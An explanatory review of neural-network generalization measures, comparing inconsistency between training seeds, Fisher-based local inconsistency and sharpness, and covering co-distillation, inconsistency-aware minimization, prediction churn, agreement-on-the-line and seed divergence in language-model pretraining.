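The Hessian of the cross-entropy loss equals the Fisher matrix plus a remainder that depends on the differences between the predicted probabilities and the labels. This remainder is close to zero on training examples that the network has learned almost perfectly, so local inconsistency computed on those examples is nearly the same as worst-case sharpness. The two can differ on held-out inputs because the network still makes mistakes there.

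### How to estimate it

A network with a million weights has a Fisher matrix with a trillion entries, so Kim and colleagues avoid building it. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Add a small random change to the weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the average KL divergence with respect to this change.
3. Rescale the gradient to length ρ and use it as the new change.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been K gradient computations, then measure the KL divergence for the last change.

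The first change has to be random because the KL divergence is at its minimum when nothing changes, so its gradient there is zero. For small changes, the gradient is approximately the Fisher matrix multiplied by the current change. Each repetition therefore stretches the change most in the direction of the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

If the eigenvalues are 10, 5 and 1 and the first change points equally in all three directions, the estimates of the largest eigenvalue after one, two and three steps are 8.9, 9.7 and 9.9. For real networks, Kim and colleagues found that three steps were often enough. They checked the algorithm on a network with 5,393 weights, small enough to compute the whole Fisher matrix, and the algorithm's estimate was 99.77% of the true maximum.

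### Is it the same thing as inconsistency between seeds?

Kim and colleagues link the two measures with an approximate argument that rests on three assumptions:

- Networks trained on the same data with different seeds have weights that scatter around a common center, equally in all directions and with a small variance s².
- The networks are close enough together for the Fisher matrix to give a good approximation of the KL divergence between them.
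- The Fisher matrix is about the same throughout this region.

The difference between two seeds then has a variance of 2s² along every weight, and averaging the approximate KL divergence gives

Inconsistency ≈ s² × trace of the Fisher matrix

Local inconsistency depends on the largest eigenvalue instead of the trace. To relate it to inconsistency, Kim and colleagues set s² = ρ²/m, where m is the number of weights. The ratio of local inconsistency to inconsistency is then m/2 times the largest eigenvalue's share of the trace.

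The largest eigenvalue's share of the Fisher matrix's trace can be anywhere from 1/m to 1, where m is the number of weights. For a network with 1.5 million weights, the ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.5 to 750,000, a range too wide to predict one measure from the other. In practice, a few large eigenvalues, roughly as many as there are classes, tend to dominate the matrix. If the largest makes up at least a tenth of the trace in a ten-class problem, the range narrows to between 75,000 and 750,000. Two networks with the same inconsistency could still have local inconsistencies that differ by a factor of ten.

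The first assumption is the most doubtful. Training runs with different seeds usually start from unrelated weights, so the final networks need not lie close together. Two networks can even compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, which puts their weights far apart. The argument fits final randomness better, which scatters networks around the bottom of one valley. The derivation therefore mainly describes the part of inconsistency that Johnson and Zhang tried to remove.

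Setting s² = ρ²/m also makes the scatter the same for every network of a given size, although real scatter depends on the learning rate and other settings. Kim and colleagues call their argument heuristic, and they did not measure inconsistency between seeds to check whether it varies with the local version.

They also prove an upper bound on the test loss that contains the largest Fisher eigenvalue. Another term in the bound grows with the square root of the number of weights. With 1.5 million weights, 45,000 training images and a weight vector ten times as long as ρ, that term alone is more than six times the largest possible loss, so the bound is useless.

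### Local inconsistency against the Hessian

Kim and colleagues tested local inconsistency on two kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10. For a small six-layer convolutional network, they varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay, with five seeds for each combination. For a wide residual network, they also varied the training length, the learning rate schedule and whether training used data augmentation. They computed all the measures on 5,000 held-out images. The table shows Kendall's tau between each measure and the gap in error.

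| Network | Local inconsistency | Hessian trace | Largest Hessian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer convolutional network | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Wide residual network | 0.37 | -0.04 | -0.12 |

Local inconsistency had no advantage on the small network, but on the larger one it was the only measure that correlated positively with the gap. Its tau of 0.37 means it ordered about 68% of pairs correctly, compared with 44% for the largest Hessian eigenvalue.

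Among wide networks with the same augmentation and weight decay, the Hessian measures correlated positively with the gap, but the correlation disappeared or reversed when Kim and colleagues pooled the groups. Andriushchenko and colleagues had found similar subgroups in 2023. Local inconsistency predicted the gap better than the Hessian measures did in the pooled collection, although its correlation was weaker than on the small network.

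Kim and colleagues attribute this to their measure's use of the network's outputs, which they expect to make it less sensitive to differences in scale. That can only be part of the explanation. The size of the allowed change is still fixed at ρ, so local inconsistency, unlike inconsistency between seeds, is as vulnerable to rescaling between layers as ordinary sharpness is. In the model abx with a squared-error loss, the rescaling that raises the largest Hessian eigenvalue from 2 to 100 raises the largest Fisher eigenvalue by the same amount.

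The estimates for the wide network also used a single step of the algorithm, so they mix the largest eigenvalue with smaller ones. The two Hessian measures are weaker than some other measures of sharpness, because neither corrects for the size of the weights and both describe the loss only infinitesimally close to the trained network.

### Stronger versions of sharpness

That last limitation matters a great deal. Cheng and colleagues compared curvature at a point with the average rise in training loss after a large random change to the weights, where the standard deviation of each weight's change was half the weight's size. They varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, and kept only networks with a training loss of 0.01 or less.

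They paired each version of sharpness with a measure of complexity. The measures included the length of the weight vector and the function norm, which measures how large the network's scores are on a fixed set of inputs after subtracting each input's average score. The prediction was that a network with both lower sharpness and lower complexity than another would also have a smaller gap in loss. The table shows how often this prediction was wrong, using curvature measured by the trace. Guessing would be wrong half the time.

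| Networks compared | Curvature and weight length | Large change and weight length | Curvature and function norm | Large change and function norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-18 without batch normalization, CIFAR-10 | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| Wide residual network without batch normalization, CIFAR-100 | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |
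| Eight groups with different networks and optimizers, pooled | 64.6% | 27.0% | 11.5% | 6.6% |

For the second group of networks, replacing curvature with the large change cut the error from chance level to 3.4%. Using the largest eigenvalue instead of the trace usually made much less difference. The Hessian at a point, which inconsistency beat in Johnson and Zhang's cases and local inconsistency beat on the wide network, is therefore a weak baseline.

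These percentages leave out every pair in which one network is sharper and the other more complex, so they look better than they would in an ordinary ranking and can't be compared directly with Kendall's tau. The wide residual network without batch normalization shows that even a large change in the weights doesn't always help.

The function norm held up best when Cheng and colleagues pooled different networks and optimizers, and like inconsistency, it depends only on outputs. Larger differences between scores mean more confident predictions, so the function norm is roughly a measure of confidence. Confidence can raise both the gap in loss and inconsistency, so it may explain some of inconsistency's success. Measuring confidence takes only one network, so comparing inconsistency with the function norm on the same networks would show how much the additional seeds contribute.

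Two other new forms of sharpness have outperformed older ones. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) reports that its measure correlated with the gap in loss more strongly than existing sharpness measures did across 1,152 networks with different designs, optimizers and hyperparameters. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports a similar advantage for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and several other tasks. The second comparison is biased toward the new measure, because the reported correlation is the highest found after trying different values of an adjustable parameter. Choosing the parameter on one set of networks and testing it on another would be fairer.

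The best measure can also depend on the test images. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and measured the gap on both the ordinary test images and corrupted or slightly perturbed versions. Sharpness was promising on the ordinary images. On the altered ones, some measures that had correlated weakly with the ordinary gap became more informative, and the leading family of measures varied with the network. The six families tested include sharpness, weight norms and calibration but not comparisons between seeds, so we can't tell from this experiment whether inconsistency would keep its lead on altered images.

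## Does training networks to agree shrink the gap?

Researchers have tested this by penalizing differences between networks during training and checking whether the networks do better on new data. They usually do, but much of the evidence is about test error rather than the gap, and the penalty also changes things other than agreement.

An experiment that trains networks to agree can rule out explanations that a correlation can't. For example, if networks with more training data agree more and also have smaller gaps, inconsistency would predict the gap even if it didn't affect it. If researchers add only a penalty for inconsistency and keep the data, network and learning rate fixed, those three can't explain a change in the gap. But the penalty can have several effects at once. Besides discouraging confidence, it can keep networks from memorizing odd examples or make them fit the training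 data less well.

How the agreement comes about also matters, because removing the randomness from training makes networks agree without making them more accurate. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 several times. Pairs of runs disagreed on 8.0% of test images, and accuracy averaged 91.7%. When they fixed every random draw and trained on a CPU, disagreement fell to zero, but accuracy was still about 91.8%. A penalty that encourages agreement is a more informative test because each network keeps its own random draws.

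### Co-distillation

Co-distillation trains two networks side by side and penalizes each for differing from the other. Anil, Pereyra and colleagues (2018), in *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation*, gave the method its name and used it mainly to spread training over more machines. The version that Johnson and Zhang used works as follows:

1. Give networks A and B different random initial weights.
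2. Draw a separate batch of labeled examples for each network.
3. On A's batch, compute A's cross-entropy loss plus β times the average of KL(f(B, x) ‖ f(A, x)). Change A's weights to lower this sum, treating B's predictions as fixed.
4. Do the same for B with the roles reversed.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until training ends, then keep either network.

The penalty works like a second set of labels, because A can lower it only by moving its probabilities toward B's. They set β to 1, which puts A's best prediction on a training example halfway between the true label and B's prediction. If B gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, A's target is 0.8. B's target then becomes 0.9, A's becomes 0.95, and so on. So two networks that can fit the data still become confident, but each slows the other down on examples that only one of them has memorized.

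The algorithm controls agreement only on the training inputs. Inconsistency is measured on new inputs, so a low penalty during training doesn't guarantee low inconsistency, just as a low training loss doesn't guarantee a low test loss. Two networks could also learn to match each other's predictions without making the training procedure more consistent. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested for this by comparing networks from separate co-distillation runs, which used a penalty with the KL divergence in both directions. On CIFAR-100, disagreement fell from 26.8% to 17.7%, and accuracy rose from 73.3% to 76.6%.

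Johnson and Zhang measured the gap in loss itself in the ten cases where they compared inconsistency with sharpness. Penalizing inconsistency generally reduced the gap, and in several of those cases sharpness stayed relatively high. In four of the ten cases, every network had a training error of 0.2% or less, so a smaller gap there can't come from many more mistakes on the training data, though it could still come partly from lower confidence.

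### Ensembles and distillation

In their other experiments with the penalty, Johnson and Zhang reported test error instead of the gap, to show the practical benefit. In several of these, they trained 18-layer networks on Food101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of food, and also formed ensembles by averaging the scores of two networks.

| Predictor | Test error | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 17.09% | 0.30 |
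| Ensemble of two ordinary networks | 14.99% | 0.14 |
| Ensemble of two consistency-trained networks | 14.07% | 0.10 |

Inconsistency drops from 0.30 to 0.14, which is roughly the drop expected from averaging two independent networks. Averaging halves the variance of their scores, and for small differences the KL divergence is roughly proportional to that variance, which would give 0.15.

Averaging also affects the gap in loss directly. If A, B and E are the probabilities that the two networks and their ensemble predict for an input, then

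Average loss of A and B − loss of E = ½ KL(E ‖ A) + ½ KL(E ‖ B)

Suppose there are two classes and two networks give the correct one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Averaging their logits produces an ensemble that gives it a probability of 0.75. The networks' average loss is 0.40 and the ensemble's is 0.29, a reduction of 0.11. The reduction is the same whichever class is correct, and it is zero if the networks agree. Since trained networks usually differ more on new inputs than on training examples, averaging lowers test loss more than training loss, which shrinks the gap.

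An ensemble therefore gains from disagreement among its members. The formula explains this benefit without Johnson and Zhang's assumption that ensembles generalize better because they are more consistent with one another. The further drop from 14.99% to 14.07% is better evidence for the penalty, because both ensembles contain two networks. Networks trained for consistency disagree less and so gain less from averaging, which means the improvement probably comes from better individual networks.

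Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the predicted probabilities of another, the teacher. Johnson and Zhang trained 18-layer students with three kinds of teacher. The table shows test error, with inconsistency in parentheses.

| Where they used the consistency penalty | Teacher: 18-layer ensemble | Teacher: 50-layer ensemble | Teacher: pretrained EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
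| Nowhere | 15.74% (0.19) | 14.95% (0.21) | 14.61% (0.22) |
| Student only | 14.99% (0.14) | 14.28% (0.15) | 13.89% (0.14) |
| Student and teacher | 14.41% (0.10) | 13.63% (0.12) | 13.06% (0.08) |

For each teacher, error and inconsistency fell together. But without the penalty, switching to a more knowledgeable teacher lowered error by up to 1.1 points while inconsistency rose slightly, so lower inconsistency doesn't explain all of a student's improvement. The cleanest test applies the penalty only to the student, because applying it to the teacher too can make the teacher more accurate, which would help the student anyway.

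Training a student network to match its teacher is a separate goal from making seeds agree, and closer matching doesn't reliably improve generalization. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) describes students with the same architecture as their teacher that generalize better because they fail to match it. When the teachers were large ensembles, however, closer matching improved generalization. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and the student's performance.

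### Adding the penalty to strong methods

Johnson and Zhang also tested whether the penalty improves methods that already work well. In one experiment, with 4,000 labeled and 41,000 unlabeled CIFAR-10 images, they started from a method that trains a network to make the same prediction for lightly and heavily altered versions of an unlabeled image. Penalizing differences between two such networks on the unlabeled images lowered test error from 4.33% to 3.95%. This penalty covers about ten times as many images as have labels, so it comes closer to controlling inconsistency on new data.

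In the other experiment, they used sharpness-aware minimization to fine-tune an ImageNet-pretrained network to classify Food101 images. Adding the penalty lowered test error from 6.00% to 5.77%. Training two networks doubles the computation, so they also ran the original method for twice as many updates. That did not lower its test error, so extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

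### A smaller gap can come with a higher test error

A penalty can shrink the gap by raising the training loss. These invented results show how.

| Penalty | Training loss | Test loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Moderate | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Too strong | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The strongest penalty gives the smallest gap but the highest test loss. In the extreme case, two networks could agree perfectly by giving every class the same probability on every input.

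Sodhani, Delalleau and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Codistillation for Distributed Training*, saw a milder form of this on ImageNet. With constant weight decay, co-distilled 50-layer networks had higher training loss and lower validation accuracy than networks trained ordinarily on the same total number of processors. They concluded that the co-distillation penalty already limits overfitting, so adding full weight decay is too much. Lowering the weight decay in stages, from 0.0005 to zero, nearly eliminated the difference in accuracy.

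Johnson and Zhang kept weight decay fixed within each of their ten cases. Their comparisons therefore measure the effect of adding the penalty to a particular training procedure, including any effect of stronger regularization overall.

### Penalizing sharpness or local inconsistency

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) intervenes on sharpness instead of agreement. Each update has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on a batch.
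2. Move the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. Compute the gradient again at this new point.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with the second gradient.

For small ρ, the loss at the new point is approximately

Loss at the original weights + ρ × length of the gradient

SAM favors weights where the loss is low and doesn't rise steeply nearby. It computes two gradients per update, so it takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

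Kim and colleagues' inconsistency-aware minimization (IAM) looks for the small weight change that alters the network's predictions most. One variant, IAM-S, applies this change and then follows steps 3 and 4 of SAM. The other, IAM-D, adds β times the local inconsistency to the training loss. Computing this penalty requires no labels, so it can also use unlabeled inputs. The table shows test error in ordinary training with labels. It also includes results for an adaptive form of SAM that accounts for the size of each weight.

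| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 50-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.68% | 19.17% | 22.66% |
| SAM | 3.31% | 17.63% | 21.80% |
| Adaptive SAM | 3.15% | 17.15% | – |
| IAM-S | 3.28% | 16.82% | 21.72% |
| IAM-D | 3.28% | 17.16% | 21.36% |

The better IAM variant beat SAM by 0.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.4 on ImageNet. Extra computation doesn't explain its advantage over ordinary training, because Kim and colleagues also ran ordinary training for twice as many epochs and reported the better of the two results. But adaptive SAM did best on CIFAR-10 and matched IAM-D on CIFAR-100, so the case for targeting inconsistency instead of sharpness is modest.

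These figures are test errors, not generalization gaps. Kim and colleagues took the lowest test error during each run and averaged it over three runs. Choosing the lowest error makes all the methods look slightly better than they would on fresh data.

A more accurate search for the worst weight change, using three gradient steps instead of one, also lowered IAM-D's error on CIFAR-10 from 3.28% to 2.99%, at 1.6 times the computation. This suggests that the direction of the change matters and that the penalty does more than add noise to training. Kim and colleagues did not test whether networks trained this way also agree more across seeds.

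### When labels are scarce

IAM-D's advantage is clearest when most training images have no labels. Kim and colleagues also combined it with FixMatch, which uses a network's confident predictions on unlabeled images as training labels for heavily altered versions of the same images. The table shows test error on CIFAR-10.

| Method | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.82% | 22.45% |
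| SAM | 63.91% | 19.95% |
| IAM-D | 61.77% | 15.07% |
| FixMatch | 6.26% | 4.10% |
| FixMatch with IAM-D | 5.30% | 3.88% |

Ordinary training and SAM did not use the unlabeled images, so IAM-D's lead over them combines the benefits of more data and the penalty. The comparison with FixMatch is fairer, because FixMatch uses the unlabeled images with or without IAM-D. On CIFAR-100 with 2,500 labels, adding IAM-D lowered FixMatch's error from 32.84% to 28.95%.

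With 250 CIFAR-10 labels, adding SAM to FixMatch's loss on the labeled images raised the error from 6.26% to 9.90%. Kim and colleagues argue that flatness on so few images may not reflect flatness on the rest of the data. With the same number of labels, IAM-D without FixMatch still misclassified more than 60% of test images.

### Prediction churn

A company that retrains a model often wants its predictions to stay the same unless there is a good reason to change them. Prediction churn is the share of inputs whose predicted class changes. It is calculated the same way as disagreement, but it can also compare models trained on different data or with different designs. Since low churn is useful in itself, some methods reduce it without improving accuracy.

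Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared several methods on ImageNet, measuring churn between separate runs of the same method.

| Training method | Accuracy | Churn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.00% | 15.22% |
| Distillation from an ensemble of two | 75.83% | 12.92% |
| Co-distillation, original penalty | 76.12% | 11.62% |
| Co-distillation, KL divergence in both directions | 76.74% | 11.45% |

The original co-distillation penalty, from Anil and colleagues, cut churn by almost a quarter but barely changed accuracy. It also raised the calibration error of individual networks from 3.7 to 12.0 percentage points. The two-way penalty produced about the same churn with higher accuracy and a calibration error of 2.4 points. Networks that agree about equally often can therefore differ in accuracy and calibration. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, however, all three methods improved both churn and accuracy.

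Another approach trains a new model to agree with the one it replaces. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) shows that distilling from the old model is equivalent to training under an explicit limit on churn. Distillation can preserve the old model's mistakes along with its correct answers.

Prastalo and Jablonka trained pairs of networks on different resamples of the same chemistry data, penalized differences between them and averaged their predictions. Across nine datasets, churn fell by a median of 65%, while accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points on average. Averaging accounts for part of the reduction, but churn was a median of 45% lower than with averaging alone. They chose the strongest penalty they tried that kept accuracy on one dataset within two percentage points of ordinary training.

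The same penalty was far too strong for pretrained networks. It lowered accuracy by 26 points on a set of bird photographs and by 11 to 18 points for a chemistry model. A penalty one-thirtieth as strong preserved accuracy and still reduced churn.

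## Do these measures work for pretrained models and language models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from image networks trained for many epochs. Only two of Johnson and Zhang's ten cases were text-classification tasks. During pretraining, language models learn to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Many train on most of that text only once, which almost removes the generalization gap.

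### A gap near zero when the text is new

At each training step, a model computes its loss on a batch before that batch affects the weights. If the text is new, this loss is an unbiased estimate of the current test loss, so training loss averaged over nearby batches is almost the same as test loss. Test loss is also easy to measure because the text itself contains the correct next tokens, so nobody has to label it.

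In single-pass training, different seeds can still produce different models. Johnson and Zhang's theorem allows this because it gives only an upper limit on the generalization gap. Inconsistency between these models therefore can't indicate how large the gap is.

### Seeds converge, diverge and converge again

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured inconsistency throughout pretraining. They used open language models from the Pythia family with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. For each size, they calculated the average KL divergence between five seeds' next-token probabilities on 4,662 tokens of held-out text. Each training run had 143,000 steps of about two million tokens, roughly one pass through the Pile, a 300-billion-token text collection. The seed determined both the initial weights and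 the order of the text.

| Training steps | KL divergence between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Barely changes | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | How common each token is, regardless of context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Tokens that fit the context, as the models begin to use it |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly, faster in larger models | Tokens that fit the context, with better use of distant text |

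Held-out loss fell throughout, even while the seeds were diverging. To see how models can improve while becoming less alike, suppose that in some context the words A and B each come next half the time.

| | Probability of A | Probability of B | All other words | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, both seeds | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| Later, first seed | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.06 |
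| Later, second seed | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.06 |

Each model's loss falls by almost two-thirds, but the KL divergence between the two models rises from 0 to 0.44. Both have learned that A and B are likely, and one assigns a higher probability to A while the other assigns a higher probability to B.

In the last phase, the smallest models hardly converged and ended with about the same KL divergence as at the start. This phase begins around when models develop induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilize training, but their only evidence is that the two coincide.

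The learning rate may also contribute. It rises for the first 1,430 steps and then gradually declines, which would reduce noise in the later steps and bring the seeds closer together. The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because the three smallest sizes had the same one but converged to different degrees.

Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly the same phases when they tested the Pythia models on picking the grammatical sentence from a pair. A set of BERT models trained with different seeds also diverged and then slowly converged, although the set had no checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from the first 20,000 steps after initialization.

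The KL divergence between seeds varies widely around its average, depending on the word. Models trained from different seeds ended up making similar predictions for frequent tokens and for function words such as determiners and pronouns, but differed much more on rare tokens and on content words such as nouns. For rare tokens, the KL divergence was higher at the end of training than at the start, even though the models had become better at predicting them. Measured inconsistency therefore depends on how much rare vocabulary the test text contains.

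*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) used Cohen's kappa to compare how models trained with different seeds answered multiple-choice questions. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On two of the easier tests, it peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and settled near 0.5 from about step 10,000. If the four answers were equally common, disagreement rose from about 22.5% to 37.5%.

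Most of the improvement in accuracy came after step 1,000, so disagreement rose while test error fell. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models chose the same wrong answers at first. Here too, shared mistakes make early disagreement far too low an estimate of test error.

### Finding runs with loss spikes

The PolyPythia suite adds nine seeds to the original run at each of five model sizes, for a total of 50 runs. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for runs whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They found only two, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-weight model. These were also the only runs with loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training loss).

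Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, could identify the same two runs, seeds 3 and 4, from the KL divergence between the final models. They estimated this divergence from the log-probabilities that each model gave to 10,000 passages of text. Ordinary seeds differed from each other by about 0.1 bits per byte, roughly a seventh of the estimated information content of the text. Seeds 3 and 4 differed from the others by clearly more.

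But a bad run doesn't necessarily have a large gap, because a loss spike can make a model worse on all text, including its training text. The spike is also visible in the training loss, without a second seed. Two runs of a single size are also weak evidence. Fehlauer and colleagues included seed 3 in their sample, where it appears in four of the ten pairs for their largest model, so their KL divergence for that size is probably higher than it would be for ordinary runs.

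### When the training text repeats

A substantial gap returns when models see the same text many times. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while the text on the web grows by only 3%. To study what happens when text runs short, they trained models on only 200 million tokens.

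Training a model with 300 million weights for more epochs kept lowering its training loss, but validation loss eventually rose, so the gap widened. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. When the researchers raised the weight decay, which for the largest models meant about 30 times the usual value, validation loss fell steadily as model size increased.

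Later work supports this. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also reports that repeated text loses almost all its value after a few epochs and that further training then raises the held-out loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that larger models overfit faster on repeated text and that strong weight decay reduces this overfitting by about 70%.

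The gap is harder to notice if only part of the text repeats. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), 10% of the training tokens come from repeated documents. If the gap were 2.0 on the repeated documents and zero on the new ones, the average gap would be only 0.2.

One can estimate inconsistency from the ensembles of Kim, Kotha and colleagues, although they did not measure it. They averaged the logits of models trained with different seeds. As with the image ensembles described earlier, this reduces the loss by the average KL divergence from the ensemble to its members, whatever the correct next token is. A single model with 300 million weights had a loss of 3.57, and the estimated loss for an ensemble of infinitely many such models was 3.34, a reduction of 0.23. If the models' predictions differ only slightly, the inconsistency between two seeds is about twice that.

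The seeds differed this much even though their losses were nearly equal, with a standard deviation of only 0.008 across five runs. Varying only the initial weights or only the data order provided most of the benefit of an ensemble.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues also looked for the best settings for a very large ensemble. These had twice as many epochs and half the weight decay, which probably made each member overfit more. The ensemble's estimated loss fell to 3.27. A single model trained with these settings had a loss of at least 3.57, so the reduction from averaging rose to at least 0.30.

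Models trained from different seeds therefore differed more under the settings that encourage overfitting, as expected if inconsistency tracks the gap. This evidence is suggestive, because it comes from only two training procedures and an extrapolation from small ensembles.

These experiments did not measure sharpness, so they don't show whether sharpness tracks the generalization gap when text repeats. Kishino and colleagues found that late in Pythia's training, when the number of steps increased tenfold, the squared distance traveled by the weights also grew about tenfold, but the KL divergence between the model's predictions and those of the starting model typically grew only about 1.6-fold. They consider this consistent with the idea that training favors flat regions of the loss.

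### Fine-tuning from a shared checkpoint

Developers often adapt a pretrained model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of that task. Labels can be scarce, so a measure that doesn't need them would be useful. But fine-tuning runs with different seeds start from the same checkpoint, and if the runs are short, they may all keep its mistakes. Disagreement then underestimates test error, as it did when pretrained networks that had learned from photos were tested on sketches.

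When Kim, Kotha and colleagues averaged the weights of models pretrained separately from scratch, the result did little better than random guessing. Averaging models that had continued training from one checkpoint produced a model that slightly outperformed an ensemble of them, probably because those runs had stayed in the same valley of the loss. The argument for local inconsistency assumes that models trained with different seeds scatter around a common center, so it is more plausible for fine-tuning than for training from scratch.

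Even so, runs from a shared checkpoint don't make all the same mistakes. Kim, Kotha and colleagues continued training a three-billion-parameter Llama model on four billion tokens of mathematical text. A single model averaged 35.8% on three mathematics tests, and an ensemble of eight averaged 40.6%. The fine-tuned copies of BERT described earlier also had very different error rates on unusual sentence pairs.

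### Agreement-on-the-line

When test data differ from training data, agreement can be useful even if it doesn't equal accuracy. Under many such shifts, networks' accuracy on the shifted data is linearly related to their accuracy on ordinary test data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek et al., 2022) found that in these cases, agreement between pairs of networks follows the same line. Since agreement requires no labels, one can fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy on the shifted data.

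The relationship is closest to linear after converting each percentage to a z-score with the function Φ⁻¹. For instance, 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The two lines are then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on ordinary data) + b

Φ⁻¹(agreement on shifted data) = a × Φ⁻¹(agreement on ordinary data) + b

with the same a and b in both. Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 84.1% of ordinary inputs and 50% of shifted ones, and another pair agrees on 97.7% and 78.8%. The z-scores are 1 and 0 for the first pair and 2 and 0.8 for the second, so a is 0.8 and b is -0.8. A network with 93.3% accuracy on ordinary data has a z-score of 1.5. Its predicted z-score on the shifted data is 0.8 × 1.5 - 0.8 = 0.4, which means an accuracy of 65.5%.

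This method needs labels for the ordinary data but not for the shifted data. If the agreement of many pairs doesn't follow a line, the accuracies probably don't either, and the prediction is unreliable. The method predicts accuracy on shifted data, not the generalization gap.

*Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* shows that the pattern also appears in linear classifiers when the data in each class follow a Gaussian distribution. Baek and colleagues had believed it held only for neural networks.

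The pattern is less certain for fine-tuned models. Accuracy is usually lower on shifted data, so agreement must also fall to follow the same line, but models that share a checkpoint may keep agreeing. A team from Carnegie Mellon University and the Bosch Center for AI tested this in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) by varying one source of randomness at a time and predicting performance on shifted data. The table shows the average error of these predictions as a percentage of the true score.

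| What differs between the runs | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights of a new output layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Data order | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Training examples (a random tenth for each run) | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Runs with different initial output layers gave the best predictions in all four tests. With the other two sources of randomness, the models agreed almost as often on shifted data as on ordinary data, so the line predicted that accuracy would hardly fall. The contrast was strongest for the images, where the researchers trained only the output layer, and weaker when they fine-tuned all the weights. All three sources of randomness worked for image networks trained from scratch and for language models that generated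 their answers word by word.

The Carnegie Mellon team also combined language models with different pretraining, from 125 million to 7 billion weights, and found that they followed a common line. Predictions from this line were off by 1.6% to 6.3% of the true score on four sets of shifted questions. Using the agreement rate itself as the prediction gave errors of 23% to 27%. The calibration theorem doesn't cover pairs of models with different pretraining.

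The method did much worse when agreement was not close to linear. Under some severe image corruptions, the error exceeded 60%, and the confidence-threshold method described earlier usually did better. Agreement also gave unreliable predictions for checkpoints of OLMo, a language model with seven billion weights, when the researchers tested them without fine-tuning.

### The size of the tested models

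None of these experiments used models anywhere near the size of current leading ones.

| What researchers tested | Largest model |
|---|---|
| KL divergence between pretraining seeds | 410 million weights |
| Ensembles of seeds pretrained on repeated text | 1.4 billion weights |
| Ensembles of seeds trained further from a shared checkpoint | 3 billion weights |
| Agreement-on-the-line after fine-tuning | 7 billion weights |

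Computation is an obstacle, since training ten seeds takes ten times as much of it as training one. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten seeds of a Llama model with seven billion weights, but its checkpoints were not public when they wrote in 2025. The larger Pythia models converged faster, which is weak evidence that inconsistency may be even lower in leading models. The trend covers only models with 14 to 410 million weights, and leading models are more than a thousand times larger.

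These pretraining experiments did not directly test, even at small scale, whether inconsistency or sharpness ranks runs by their generalization gap. A direct test would vary the number of epochs on the same text, train several seeds for each number of epochs, and compare both measures with the gap.
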